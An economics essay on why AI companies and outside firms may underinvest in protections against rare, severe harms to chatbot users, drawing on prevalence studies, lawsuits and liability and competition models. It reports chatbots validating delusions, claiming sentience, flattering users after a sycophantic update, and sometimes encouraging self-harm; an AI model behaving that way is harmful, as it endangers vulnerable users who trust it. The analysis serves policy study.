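# Why markets underprovide protections against rare AI harms, and what incentives could fix that

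## What counts as a rare, severe harm to AI users

A rare, severe harm is a serious injury that affects a very small share of an AI product's users. The best-known cases involve chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some users have come to believe, over weeks of conversation, that they had made a world-changing discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. Others have disclosed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that responded badly. AI companies can detect or reduce such harm with safety tools, which range from special training of the model to referral to a crisis helpline. Some outside laboratories and charities build these tools too. Whether anyone invests enough in them is partly an economic question. Governments have long faced a similar question with medicines for rare diseases, because few firms have a reason to develop a product that few people need.

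### Share and severity

Whether a harm is rare and severe depends on the share of users who suffer it, *p*, and its severity for each of them, *s*. With *N* users, the total harm is *N* × *p* × *s*. Suppose a product flaw causes each of a million users $1 of annoyance, while an injury costs ten of them $100,000 each. Each harm totals $1 million, but 999,990 of the users never experience the injury.

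An injury is severe if it involves death, a hospital admission, an episode of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy), or a comparable loss of health. There is no natural cutoff between rare and common, but the available estimates for the most serious categories are well below 1% of users.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group, so adding the percentages would overstate the total.

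ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer, a technology newsletter, used those rates to estimate that 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal intent. The user base passed 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and one billion by September, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the October 2025 rates, a billion users would mean 700,000 and 1.5 million people a week. This is only an extrapolation. The models have changed, the mix of users may have changed too, and OpenAI warned from the start that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. Because these events are so uncommon, even a small difference in how the company detects them has a large effect on the count.

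A weekly rate also does not show how many people are affected in a year. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 560,000. If the people were different each week, it would be about 29 million. The actual total is somewhere in between, and the published rates do not narrow the range.

In a newer study from Anthropic, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of the conversations, for example where Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a round number that Sharma and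 colleagues assumed, those rates imply about 76,000 conversations of the first kind and 300,000 of the second each day.

The 0.07% and 0.076% rates are close only by coincidence. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of people whose messages suggested an emergency, however well ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% is the share of conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead the user, regardless of the user's state of mind. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how many conversations each person has.

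### Distress, harm and cause

None of these numbers counts injuries. A person who writes to a chatbot about suicide may be in danger, or may get a good answer and call a friend. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so some will appear in the conversations of any product with this many users. The rates it reports would be above zero even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

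Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs within the conversation that distortion had taken effect, meaning that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations. This is not a fraction of the 0.076%, because they checked every conversation with moderate or severe potential. They think the figure is probably a lower bound, since people who act on a false belief may never return to tell the chatbot. It is also not an injury rate, because someone can act on a false belief without coming to serious harm.

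Cause is harder still to establish, because it depends on what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Fortune (2025) reports that Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks while using ChatGPT. He broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. The lack of any earlier illness makes it more plausible that ChatGPT contributed, but people who have never used a chatbot also have first episodes, and one case cannot show whether his would have happened anyway.

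Sometimes the complaint is that a chatbot failed to get help for a user. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Even if ChatGPT did not contribute to the danger, only it was in a position to bring in someone who could help.

Deaths count as rare, severe harms whether the chatbot started the user's crisis or was merely in use during it, because a tool that gets the person to help in time is equally valuable in both cases. Cause does bear on who should pay, which is the central question in the lawsuits against OpenAI that a court has combined into a single California proceeding.

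### What people who came forward reported

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at actual injuries. It analysed 185 reports that people volunteered between August 2025 and February 2026 through a web form of the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that a chatbot harmed them. Ninety-five writers described their own experience, and the other 90 described someone else's, usually a relative's or partner's.

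Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 accounts (55%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the belief. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Thirty-nine accounts mentioned a hospital admission and 31 mentioned a lost job. Four, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

The reports leave it unsettled whether chatbots mostly worsen existing mental illness or also bring on new illness. Morrin and colleagues give the share with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis as 32%, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, the share was 55%. Raters judged that 45% of all the reports described a suspected first appearance of a new mental illness, but they often disagreed on this item. Their agreement score was 0.35, on a scale where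 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They cannot be used to estimate prevalence either, because the form reached people who already suspected a chatbot, and nobody knows how many others suffered something similar but never found the form. Nor did anyone verify the diagnoses or follow a comparison group. Many of the harms began in the second and third quarters of 2025, and in April of that year OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. This timing would be expected if the product contributed, but growth in the number of users could also explain it, as Morrin and colleagues note.

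For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the conversations themselves, 391,562 messages from 19 users. They recruited participants through a survey, advertised publicly and by word of mouth, and through journalists who had investigated cases. More logs came from the Human Line Project, so some people may appear in both studies, and one can't be treated as independent confirmation of the other.

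Moore and colleagues left out logs without evidence of delusions, which is why all 19 logs they studied contain them. Their study describes what happens during a delusional spiral. An AI model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. About 15% of user messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21% of its messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did.

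The researchers checked by hand every message the model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One participant died by suicide. The figures on violence towards others are less reliable, since the paper gives the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged it as 17% in one place and 33% in another.

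The 69 messages came from people whom the researchers sought out because something had gone wrong, so the 10% failure rate doesn't show how often chatbots fail in general. Estimating that would require starting with a group of known size, such as all the patients of a health service. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have contributed to harm, which is at least a step in that direction.

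### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose a chatbot assures a user that a chest pain is harmless, and the user stays at home and dies. This counts as a rare, severe harm because the injury is grave and presumably very few users suffer it, even though it involves no delusion or psychiatric crisis. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion of users' beliefs, values or decisions in roughly 5% of conversations about healthcare and wellness, far above the average for all topics. That figure doesn't show how often cases like this one occur, because it doesn't measure whether the advice was medically wrong or whether anyone followed it.

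Most emotional dependence is not severe enough to count. Sharma and colleagues grade it on a scale that starts with habitual checking and ends with a user who cannot function without the AI. The lower grades are real losses but usually recoverable, and only the top of the scale resembles an injury. The boundary is still blurry, because dependence can accompany something worse. For example, 105 of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project mentioned social isolation. Dependence is also easy to miss. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues had flagged for moderate or severe potential to distort, so a company that waits for complaints will not hear about many of them.

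The definition covers only harm to people who use the product. If someone used an AI system to start an epidemic, the harm might be both improbable and terrible, but its victims would not be users. The distinction matters economically because a user is a customer who can leave or complain, while a bystander has no dealings with the company. Some events involve both kinds of harm. Five of the 185 reports described harm to other people. When a deluded user attacks someone, only the user's breakdown falls within the definition, even though the same warning might have prevented both the breakdown and the victim's injuries. OpenAI made a similar distinction in a policy it described after the early cases. Its reviewers could refer an imminent threat to others to the police, but they did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

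### The tools and where they act

The earliest protection is training. AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is rewarded for those its developers prefer. For ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the model's attempts. The company estimates that one such update reduced replies that fell short of its guides by 65% to 80%. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, so whether a reply falls short is partly a matter of judgment. Companies can also use a lighter method, the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each conversation. Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to give guidance on sensitive conversations.

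Developers and outsiders then probe the model with test sets, which are collections of difficult conversations with rules for scoring the replies. Test sets protect users only indirectly, by helping developers find what to fix. In 2026, Transluce, an outside research laboratory, tested 77 model variants with simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for some older ones. Most of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, which is among the older ones, so their logs may come from a worse product than the one people use now.

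Other tools work during the conversation. A classifier is a small AI model that scans messages for signs of danger, though it raises some false alarms. When Anthropic's classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner directs the user to human help. OpenAI switches sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds users to take breaks during long sessions.

The banner leads to the last stage, referral to a human being. Anthropic takes its list of helplines from ThroughLine, an outside organisation whose network covers more than 170 countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out a more elaborate arrangement:

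1. An adult user names another adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation.
3. Trained staff review the case, with a target of less than an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and no transcript.

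ChatGPT's crisis alert can fail at any step. It protects only people who set it up beforehand, and Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that the setup could be too difficult for someone in crisis. ChatGPT has a similar alert for the parents of teenagers, and Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that it had not worked. Human review is also limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the volume of disturbing messages.

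Monitoring, finally, means reviewing many conversations after they have happened, as Sharma and colleagues did, to learn how often something goes wrong. A company finds only the problems it decides to look for. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that ran in Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see the scale of the problem.

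### How far the comparison with rare diseases holds

OpenAI compares detecting these conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Like a rare disease, these harms affect few people but are serious for each of them. Their rarity also makes evidence scarce. Moore and colleagues ended up with only 19 usable logs, even though a support group and national press coverage helped them find participants.

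The comparison fails because a pharmaceutical company does not normally cause the disease its drug treats, while an AI company may be contributing to the injuries. An ordinary product decision, such as the update that made ChatGPT too flattering, could raise or lower their number. The best remedy may therefore be a change to the product rather than a separate tool. Public money is also harder to justify, since a subsidy might pay a company to repair damage it caused.

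Rare AI harms also differ from rare diseases in how easily a company can reach the people affected. Patients with a rare disease are scattered across clinics and often undiagnosed, so a drug maker has to find them. OpenAI already handles every conversation in which a ChatGPT user shows signs of danger, and it can change the replies for all of them with one update. Doctors can prescribe a new drug whoever makes it, but an outside firm's better classifier reaches ChatGPT's users only if OpenAI installs it.

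## Whether and why AI companies underspend on rare harms

Outside firms can protect users only through the AI companies, so protection against rare harms depends mainly on how much those companies choose to spend on it. There is a simple economic argument that they spend too little. A company pays for only part of the harm its product does. Users cannot tell which chatbot is less likely to fail them in a crisis, so making one safer attracts few extra customers. Safeguards also inconvenience the great majority of users, who were never in danger. A company that delays a release for more testing may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

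Economists say protection is underprovided when spending one more dollar on it would prevent more than a dollar of harm. A death does not by itself prove underprovision, because preventing the last few injuries might cost more than saving many more lives elsewhere.

### When the company pays only part of the harm

A cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides is an externality. A short model shows how much it matters. Suppose that an AI product would cause *H* dollars of expected harm a year without any protection. The company spends *x* on safety tools, and the harm that remains is *H* × exp(−*kx*), where *k* measures how fast spending reduces it. The exponential form builds in diminishing returns, because the first dollars remove the most harm. The company expects to pay a share *s* of what remains, counting compensation, legal fees, fines and lost customers. It chooses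 *x* to minimise its own total cost:

*x* + *s* × *H* × exp(−*kx*)

The company's total cost is lowest when the last dollar it spends saves it exactly one dollar, so *s* × *k* × *H* × exp(−*kx*) = 1. The company therefore spends ln(*skH*)/*k* and leaves 1/(*sk*) of harm. If *skH* is 1 or less, even the first dollar costs more than it saves, and the company spends nothing. Society bears all of the harm, so the best level of spending for society is found by setting *s* = 1.

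With the invented round numbers *H* = $500 million and 1/*k* = $20 million, each $20 million spent removes about 63% of the remaining harm.

| Share the company pays (*s*) | Spending | Harm left | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $64m | $20m | $84m |
| 50% | $51m | $40m | $91m |
| 25% | $37m | $80m | $117m |
| 10% | $18m | $200m | $218m |
| 4% or less | $0 | $500m | $500m |

Each time the share of the harm that a company pays for halves, its spending falls by $14 million and the harm doubles, until spending reaches zero. The loss to society grows faster as the share falls. A company that pays for half the harm leaves society only about $6 million worse off than one that pays for all of it, because the $14 million it saves would have prevented only about $20 million of harm. At a tenth, the loss is $134 million. The argument that AI companies underspend therefore depends on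 showing that they pay for a small share of the harm, not just less than all of it, which is true of most industries.

The share of injured users' losses that a company pays could easily be low. If a quarter of injured users bring a claim, half of those win or settle, and they recover 80% of their losses, the company pays 10% of the total. The true proportions are unknown, but all three are lower because it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a breakdown.

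Publicity, by contrast, pushes companies to spend more. The lost customers and political trouble that follow one widely reported death might hurt a company more than any court award would. If the company expects to lose twice the harm, *s* is 2 and the model gives spending of $78 million, which is more than is best for society. Legal fees have a similar effect, since the company pays them on top of any compensation to the victim.

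Another objection is that a company doesn't receive all the benefits of its product, either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a single company deciding when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. Let *C* be the benefit to consumers, *D* the harm to society from an unsafe system and *L* the part of that harm for which the company is liable, all measured in units of the company's profit from a safe system. The company makes the choice that is best for society when *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*). If consumers gain three times as much as the company, it should be liable for only a quarter of the harm, because full liability would keep useful products off the market.

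That result applies to decisions about whether and when to release a product. It does not apply to the decision to add a better crisis classifier to a product that is already out, because the product's benefits stay the same either way. For that decision, the right share is still 100%, unless the safeguard makes the product less useful.

### When the company cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of a $500 million court judgment against a company with $50 million in assets. Under any liability rule, the company can lose at most a tenth of the damages, so its share in the model cannot exceed 10%. This is called the judgment-proof problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the research and reports strong evidence for the effect in studies of environmental liability.

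Safety is less costly for the owners of a nearly insolvent company, because the money spent on it might otherwise go to creditors. This matters less when an accident is unlikely. Owners also lose future profits if the company fails. According to a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that Trout discusses, this can make a firm too careful if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but if poor profits are the main threat, the firm takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest. Evans and Gilpatric were considering pollution, though, and Trout points out that safety can raise profits when the potential victims are customers.

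Character.AI, a chatbot company whose users talk to real or fictional characters, fits parts of this account. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that it resulted from his intimate conversations with the company's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Other families also sued, including one in a case about a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The companies disclosed no terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability.

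On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a form of US bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It owed more than $50 million and had a $20 million bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The bid was for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. If the sale raised only Disney's $20 million and the company had little else, its creditors could not all be repaid in full. People with injury claims usually rank behind secured lenders in a US bankruptcy.

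Lawsuits were not the main reason for Character.AI's collapse. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from a court declaration by the chief executive. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It would have lost money without any lawsuits, although it says legal costs contributed.

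The case shows how a company can become judgment-proof over time. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, when it could presumably have paid damages for a few wrongful deaths. By the time families had sued and negotiated, it had much less left. A start-up that expects either to grow enormously or to fail has little reason to worry about claims that would arrive after it fails.

Still, Character.AI did respond to the threat of liability. In October 2025, as lawsuits mounted and regulators took an interest, it announced a ban on open-ended chats for everyone under 18. The families had also sued Google, which had plenty of money and had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed some of its technology in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024. Lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility. It's not yet clear how the bankruptcy will affect the families, and Bot Mutiny found nothing in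 the filings it reviewed about how the court would treat the lawsuits.

Trout asks whether AI companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Trout was less sure about OpenAI, which lost about $5 billion in 2024, though investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. Those figures are now out of date. The test is also about catastrophes, and it is very demanding for injuries to users, since $20 billion would pay for 2,000 awards of $10 million each.

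The claims against OpenAI are growing quickly. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and delusions, and dangerous medical advice. Florida had already sued in June, so similar state claims are due to go before nine state courts.

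Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints in the same week. One is a proposed class action over children's data. The other four come from Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy and litigation group that had already filed about a dozen cases against OpenAI jointly with other firms. According to the group, the plaintiffs in one new suit allege that a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, and those in two others allege that adults developed psychosis. OpenAI has denied responsibility in an earlier case over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

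The group expects its new cases to join the combined California proceeding. How much OpenAI will pay is unknown, so its *s* is unknown too. If *s* is low, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. If OpenAI underspends, the likelier reasons are that few injured users sue, that causation is hard to prove, or that the other pressures on the company are stronger. Liability reform and compulsory insurance would address different parts of this problem.

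### Whether customers already make companies pay

One objection to the whole argument is that these victims are customers, who will pay less for a chatbot that injures its users. A factory that pollutes a river, by contrast, harms people who buy nothing from it, so only the law can make it pay. In the simplest economic models, customers know the risks and subtract the expected harm from what they are willing to pay, so the company bears the full cost of accidents even if no one sues.

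Trout concludes that market forces already give AI companies considerable reason to prevent ordinary accidents that harm customers. The standard example is hallucination, where chatbots present invented claims as fact. Any company that solved it would gain a large advantage. Users can also consult published reliability tests and reviews. Trout sees little room for insurers to improve safety in this area, which is more telling because Trout works for an insurer of AI products.

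The research that Trout reviews offers further support. Where products are close substitutes, firms may compete so hard on safety that they take too much care. A good reputation can partly make up for what customers don't know about a product. Some empirical studies find that stricter liability has little or no effect on product safety, as one would expect if market pressure already led firms to make their products safe.

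All of this depends on customers being able to tell which product is safer. Suppose one chatbot seriously injures one user in 100,000 each year and its rival injures one in 200,000. Someone who personally knows 150 users of the first would hear of a case about once in 670 years, so they couldn't learn from personal experience that the rival is twice as safe. Trout accepts that the less customers can see, the further care tends to fall below the best level. Trout also says that chatbot safety is generally visible, but that cases in which a chatbot slowly reinforces a user's delusions are an exception.

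Delusions may pose a worse problem than harms that are merely hard to see. Invented facts annoy users who discover them, but a user who is becoming deluded may enjoy the harmful conversation, as the high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest. A company that follows its customers' preferences could therefore make its product more dangerous, at least until the harm becomes obvious to customers.

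Public test results could help, because an individual user would learn nothing about rare harms from experience. A worried parent or a school could use Transluce's comparison of models, for example. News coverage helps too, but it tends to focus on the most popular product, which will have the most cases even if it is the safest.

A harm that is rare for each user can be frequent for a large company. If it affects one user in 100,000 a year, a company with a billion users would expect 10,000 cases a year, or about 27 a day. Trout argues that managers neglect very rare disasters partly because they will probably have changed jobs before one happens. That can't excuse the managers of a chatbot with a billion users, because these injuries would happen every day. A start-up with 100,000 users would expect one case a year and might not recognise it.

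Trout argues that AI companies neglect mainly catastrophes, since spending more to prevent them brings no clear competitive benefit. In one survey Trout cites, 70% of machine learning experts wanted AI safety research to have more or much more priority. When the examples of such research included biased decisions, a more frequent and less severe problem, the total was still 70%, but fewer chose "much more". The survey did not cover rare injuries to users, which fall between catastrophes and biased decisions. Trout groups accidents into small, frequent ones and large, infrequent ones, where large means above $100 million. A suicide fits neither group because it is infrequent among users but far below $100 million, and Trout sets small, infrequent accidents aside as the least concerning.

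The contrary case is therefore strong for errors that customers notice and dislike, but weak for harms they can't compare or don't recognise. Even so, it shows that a company's share of the harm isn't limited to what the courts make it pay.

### The cost to everyone else

Safeguards affect many people who don't need them. At the weekly rate OpenAI reported, 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal intent. A classifier that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people who may be in danger and 9,985 who are not. About seven in eight of the resulting interruptions would be mistakes, even though the classifier would be right about 99% of users.

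That may still be worthwhile for society. If each mistake costs a user $1 of annoyance, the total is about $10,000, which is a small amount to pay for preventing even one death. But the company bears much of the cost of annoyance, because annoyed users cancel their subscriptions, while it bears only a share of the cost of a death.

Suppose that each dollar spent on safeguards also loses the company a dollar of business. If the company expects to pay 10% of the harm (*s* = 10%), its spending falls from $18 million to about $4.5 million, and the remaining harm doubles to $400 million. The company now spends nothing unless it expects to pay more than 8% of the harm, compared with 4% before.

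However, society should count users' annoyance too. If each dollar of lost business reflects a dollar of inconvenience, the best level of spending falls from $64 million to $51 million. Ignoring the annoyance would therefore exaggerate how far companies fall short. But lost business may overstate the inconvenience, because a user who switches to a rival chatbot may lose almost nothing while the first company loses the whole subscription.

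At least one AI company has publicly described loosening safeguards for the sake of unaffected users. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said that OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, and that it would relax the restrictions in most cases. The post confirms that there is pressure to loosen safeguards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI gave in to it too far. If better tools can identify the people in danger, OpenAI should relax the rules for everyone else.

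Character.AI, by contrast, banned open-ended chats for all users under 18, most of whom had presumably come to no harm. Nolan reports that even lawyers for the families worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

Companies can avoid much of this conflict by making safeguards optional or nearly invisible. ChatGPT's trusted contact alert doesn't bother users who haven't set it up, and users may not notice a mid-conversation switch to a safer model. A company that worries about annoying its customers will favour such tools, even when a more intrusive one would protect more people.

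### Competition between companies

A company that delays a release to do more testing gives its rivals time to win customers. Choi and colleagues examine when this competitive pressure leads to premature release. In their model, two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it privately and decide in the next period. If a firm releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other firm enters.

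Suppose testing is perfect, so that a firm learns nothing extra from an early release. Each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and there is a 72% chance that both are safe. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 unit of profit per period if its system is safe and pays 4.5 units if it isn't. Releasing immediately then has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the two firms together would do best to wait and test. Now suppose the first mover keeps 70% of the market instead of 50%. If one firm waits, the other can go first and gain an extra 20% of the market, worth 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144 in the next period. That outweighs the expected loss of 0.1, so it releases early. If the first mover kept only 60%, the gain would be 0.072, which is less than the loss, and the firm would wait.

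In the same model, competition can also lead firms to release too late. When the two systems are similar and private testing is poor, a rival's release shows a firm whether its own system is safe. Each firm may then wait for the other to take the risk, and both may release later than would be best for them jointly.

The model fits rare user harms imperfectly. It assumes that an unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the first period and that the firm then withdraws it. But delusions build up over weeks, and OpenAI took some time to recognise the scale of the problem. The less a company learns about rare harms from a release, the less it can rely on correcting its mistakes afterwards.

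Competition can also raise spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Travel agencies that use the same model for customer service are an example. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The game has four steps:

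1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer for everyone.
2. It bargains with each firm over the price of access.
3. Each firm decides how much to add for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Before any help from the provider, each firm aims for a safety investment of (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)). Here *b* is how much accidents cost the firm when the model has had no extra safety training, *A* is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, *λ* is the price of safety training, and *β* is how quickly such training reduces accidents. A firm with lower accident costs can take customers from its rivals, so each invests more than would maximise the industry's total profits. If there are enough rivals with similar products, the firms also invest more than is best for firms and consumers together. This never happens with two firms, and with three it happens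 only if their products are close to interchangeable.

The provider has a weaker incentive because its investment makes every firm's product safer, but it recovers only part of the firms' gains through bargaining. It may invest less than the firms would collectively be willing to pay for. In the theoretical model, a provider with no bargaining power invests nothing. This may matter for companion apps built on AI models that anyone can download. Character.AI, for example, cut its costs by adapting such models instead of developing its own. OpenAI is both provider and seller for ChatGPT, so the bargaining problem doesn't arise there.

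Tsoy's result offers limited reassurance about rare harms because the model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers smaller errors that decline predictably with more training data. A suicide is smaller in scale than the catastrophes Tsoy excludes, but it isn't a routine error either. The main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm of accidents to consumers, though an appendix considers it. A level of safety that is "too much" by that measure could be too little once injuries are counted. The result also depends on *b*. If the firm doesn't pay for an accident, *b* is low and competition does little to improve safety, which is the same problem as a low *s* in the simpler model.

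Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the model less useful. This is reasonable for training that teaches a model to judge better when to refuse, but less so for pop-up warnings or age limits, where a company's main reason not to add them is that they make the product worse for unaffected users.

### Signs of underspending

The theories disagree, so it would help to look at what companies spend. But to tell whether they spend too little, one would need to know how much more harm the next dollar would prevent, which a total safety budget does not show. Neither the harm nor the effect of spending is well measured.

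There are some indirect signs that AI companies underspend on rare harms. OpenAI estimates that one update to ChatGPT removed most of its inadequate replies in sensitive conversations. If the update cost much less than the harm it prevented, the company had been spending too little before. But it may not have known how large the problem was. In that case, it failed because it wasn't looking closely enough, although incentives also affect where companies look. For example, OpenAI's investigators began with harms for which laws and public pressure were already well established.

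The differences between current products also suggest that some companies underspend. In Transluce's tests, the worst of the newest models reinforced delusions or mania many times as often as the best. The best results show what is technically possible, so the companies behind the worst models could probably do much better. Some may lack the money or skill, and some may have accepted more risk in exchange for a chatbot that users find warmer or less restrictive.

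Little obliges AI companies to spend more on preventing rare harms. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary. Companies can still spend generously by choice, especially if they are rich and have a reputation to protect. The argument that companies underspend is most convincing for those that are small, unprofitable and little known, because they have less to lose in court and attract less attention when something goes wrong.

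## Why few outside firms build tools against rare harms

An AI company that underspends on rare harms will also spend too little on outside tools that prevent them, because it will pay no more for a tool than the tool saves it. If the company bears a tenth of the harm its product causes, a tool that prevents $20 million of harm a year is worth at most $2 million a year to it.

Besides facing low demand, a tool maker has to recover its development costs from very few sales. Its customers can copy its methods, bargain down its prices or build their own tools. Only they have access to the conversations in which the harm occurs.

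### Fixed costs and market size

Most of the cost of a safety tool comes before the first sale. A classifier for suicidal intent needs clinicians to label examples and engineers to train and test it, but after that another copy costs almost nothing. Suppose development costs $12 million and has a one-in-three chance of success. If it succeeds, six AI companies will each pay $2 million a year for three years, or $36 million in total. Expected revenue is therefore $12 million, and the tool maker just breaks even. If two of the six companies build their own tools instead, expected revenue falls to $8 million and the tool maker drops the project.

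The loss to society is much larger. If the tool would prevent $20 million of harm a year at each company that buys it, the expected benefit with only four buyers is $80 million over three years, at a cost of $12 million. A funder could make the project viable with a $4 million grant towards development. A promise to pay $12 million if the tool works, which is a form of pull funding, would cost the same on average.

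The example also leaves out running costs and interest, both of which would make the tool less profitable. At 10% interest, three yearly payments of $12 million are worth about $30 million at the start, so even six buyers would not be enough.

Medicine offers the best evidence that inventors respond to market size. A simple comparison of sales and new drugs would confuse cause with effect, because a successful drug enlarges its own market. The classic study, Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoided this problem by using the ageing of the US population. It calculated how the potential market for each category of drug would have changed between 1970 and 2000 if people of a given age had kept using drugs at the same rate. As the baby-boom generation aged, the market shrank for drugs that mostly young people take and grew for those that middle-aged people take, and the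 number of new drugs in each category followed the same pattern. A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs, and to 4% to 6% more drugs with a new active ingredient.

Those figures overstate how responsive inventors are. When the potential market grew by 1%, actual sales grew by about 4%, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales. In *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) restate the result as 1% to 1.5% more new drugs for each 1% of actual market size. After also reviewing later studies, they put the typical long-run response to a 1% change in US revenue at between 0.25% and 1.5%.

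The low end of that range comes largely from *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), which estimated a response of only 0.23% and calculated that it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to produce one new drug. But the paper measured worldwide revenue, and sales outside the US are less profitable. Every study in the review finds that more revenue brings more innovation, though estimates of how much vary widely.

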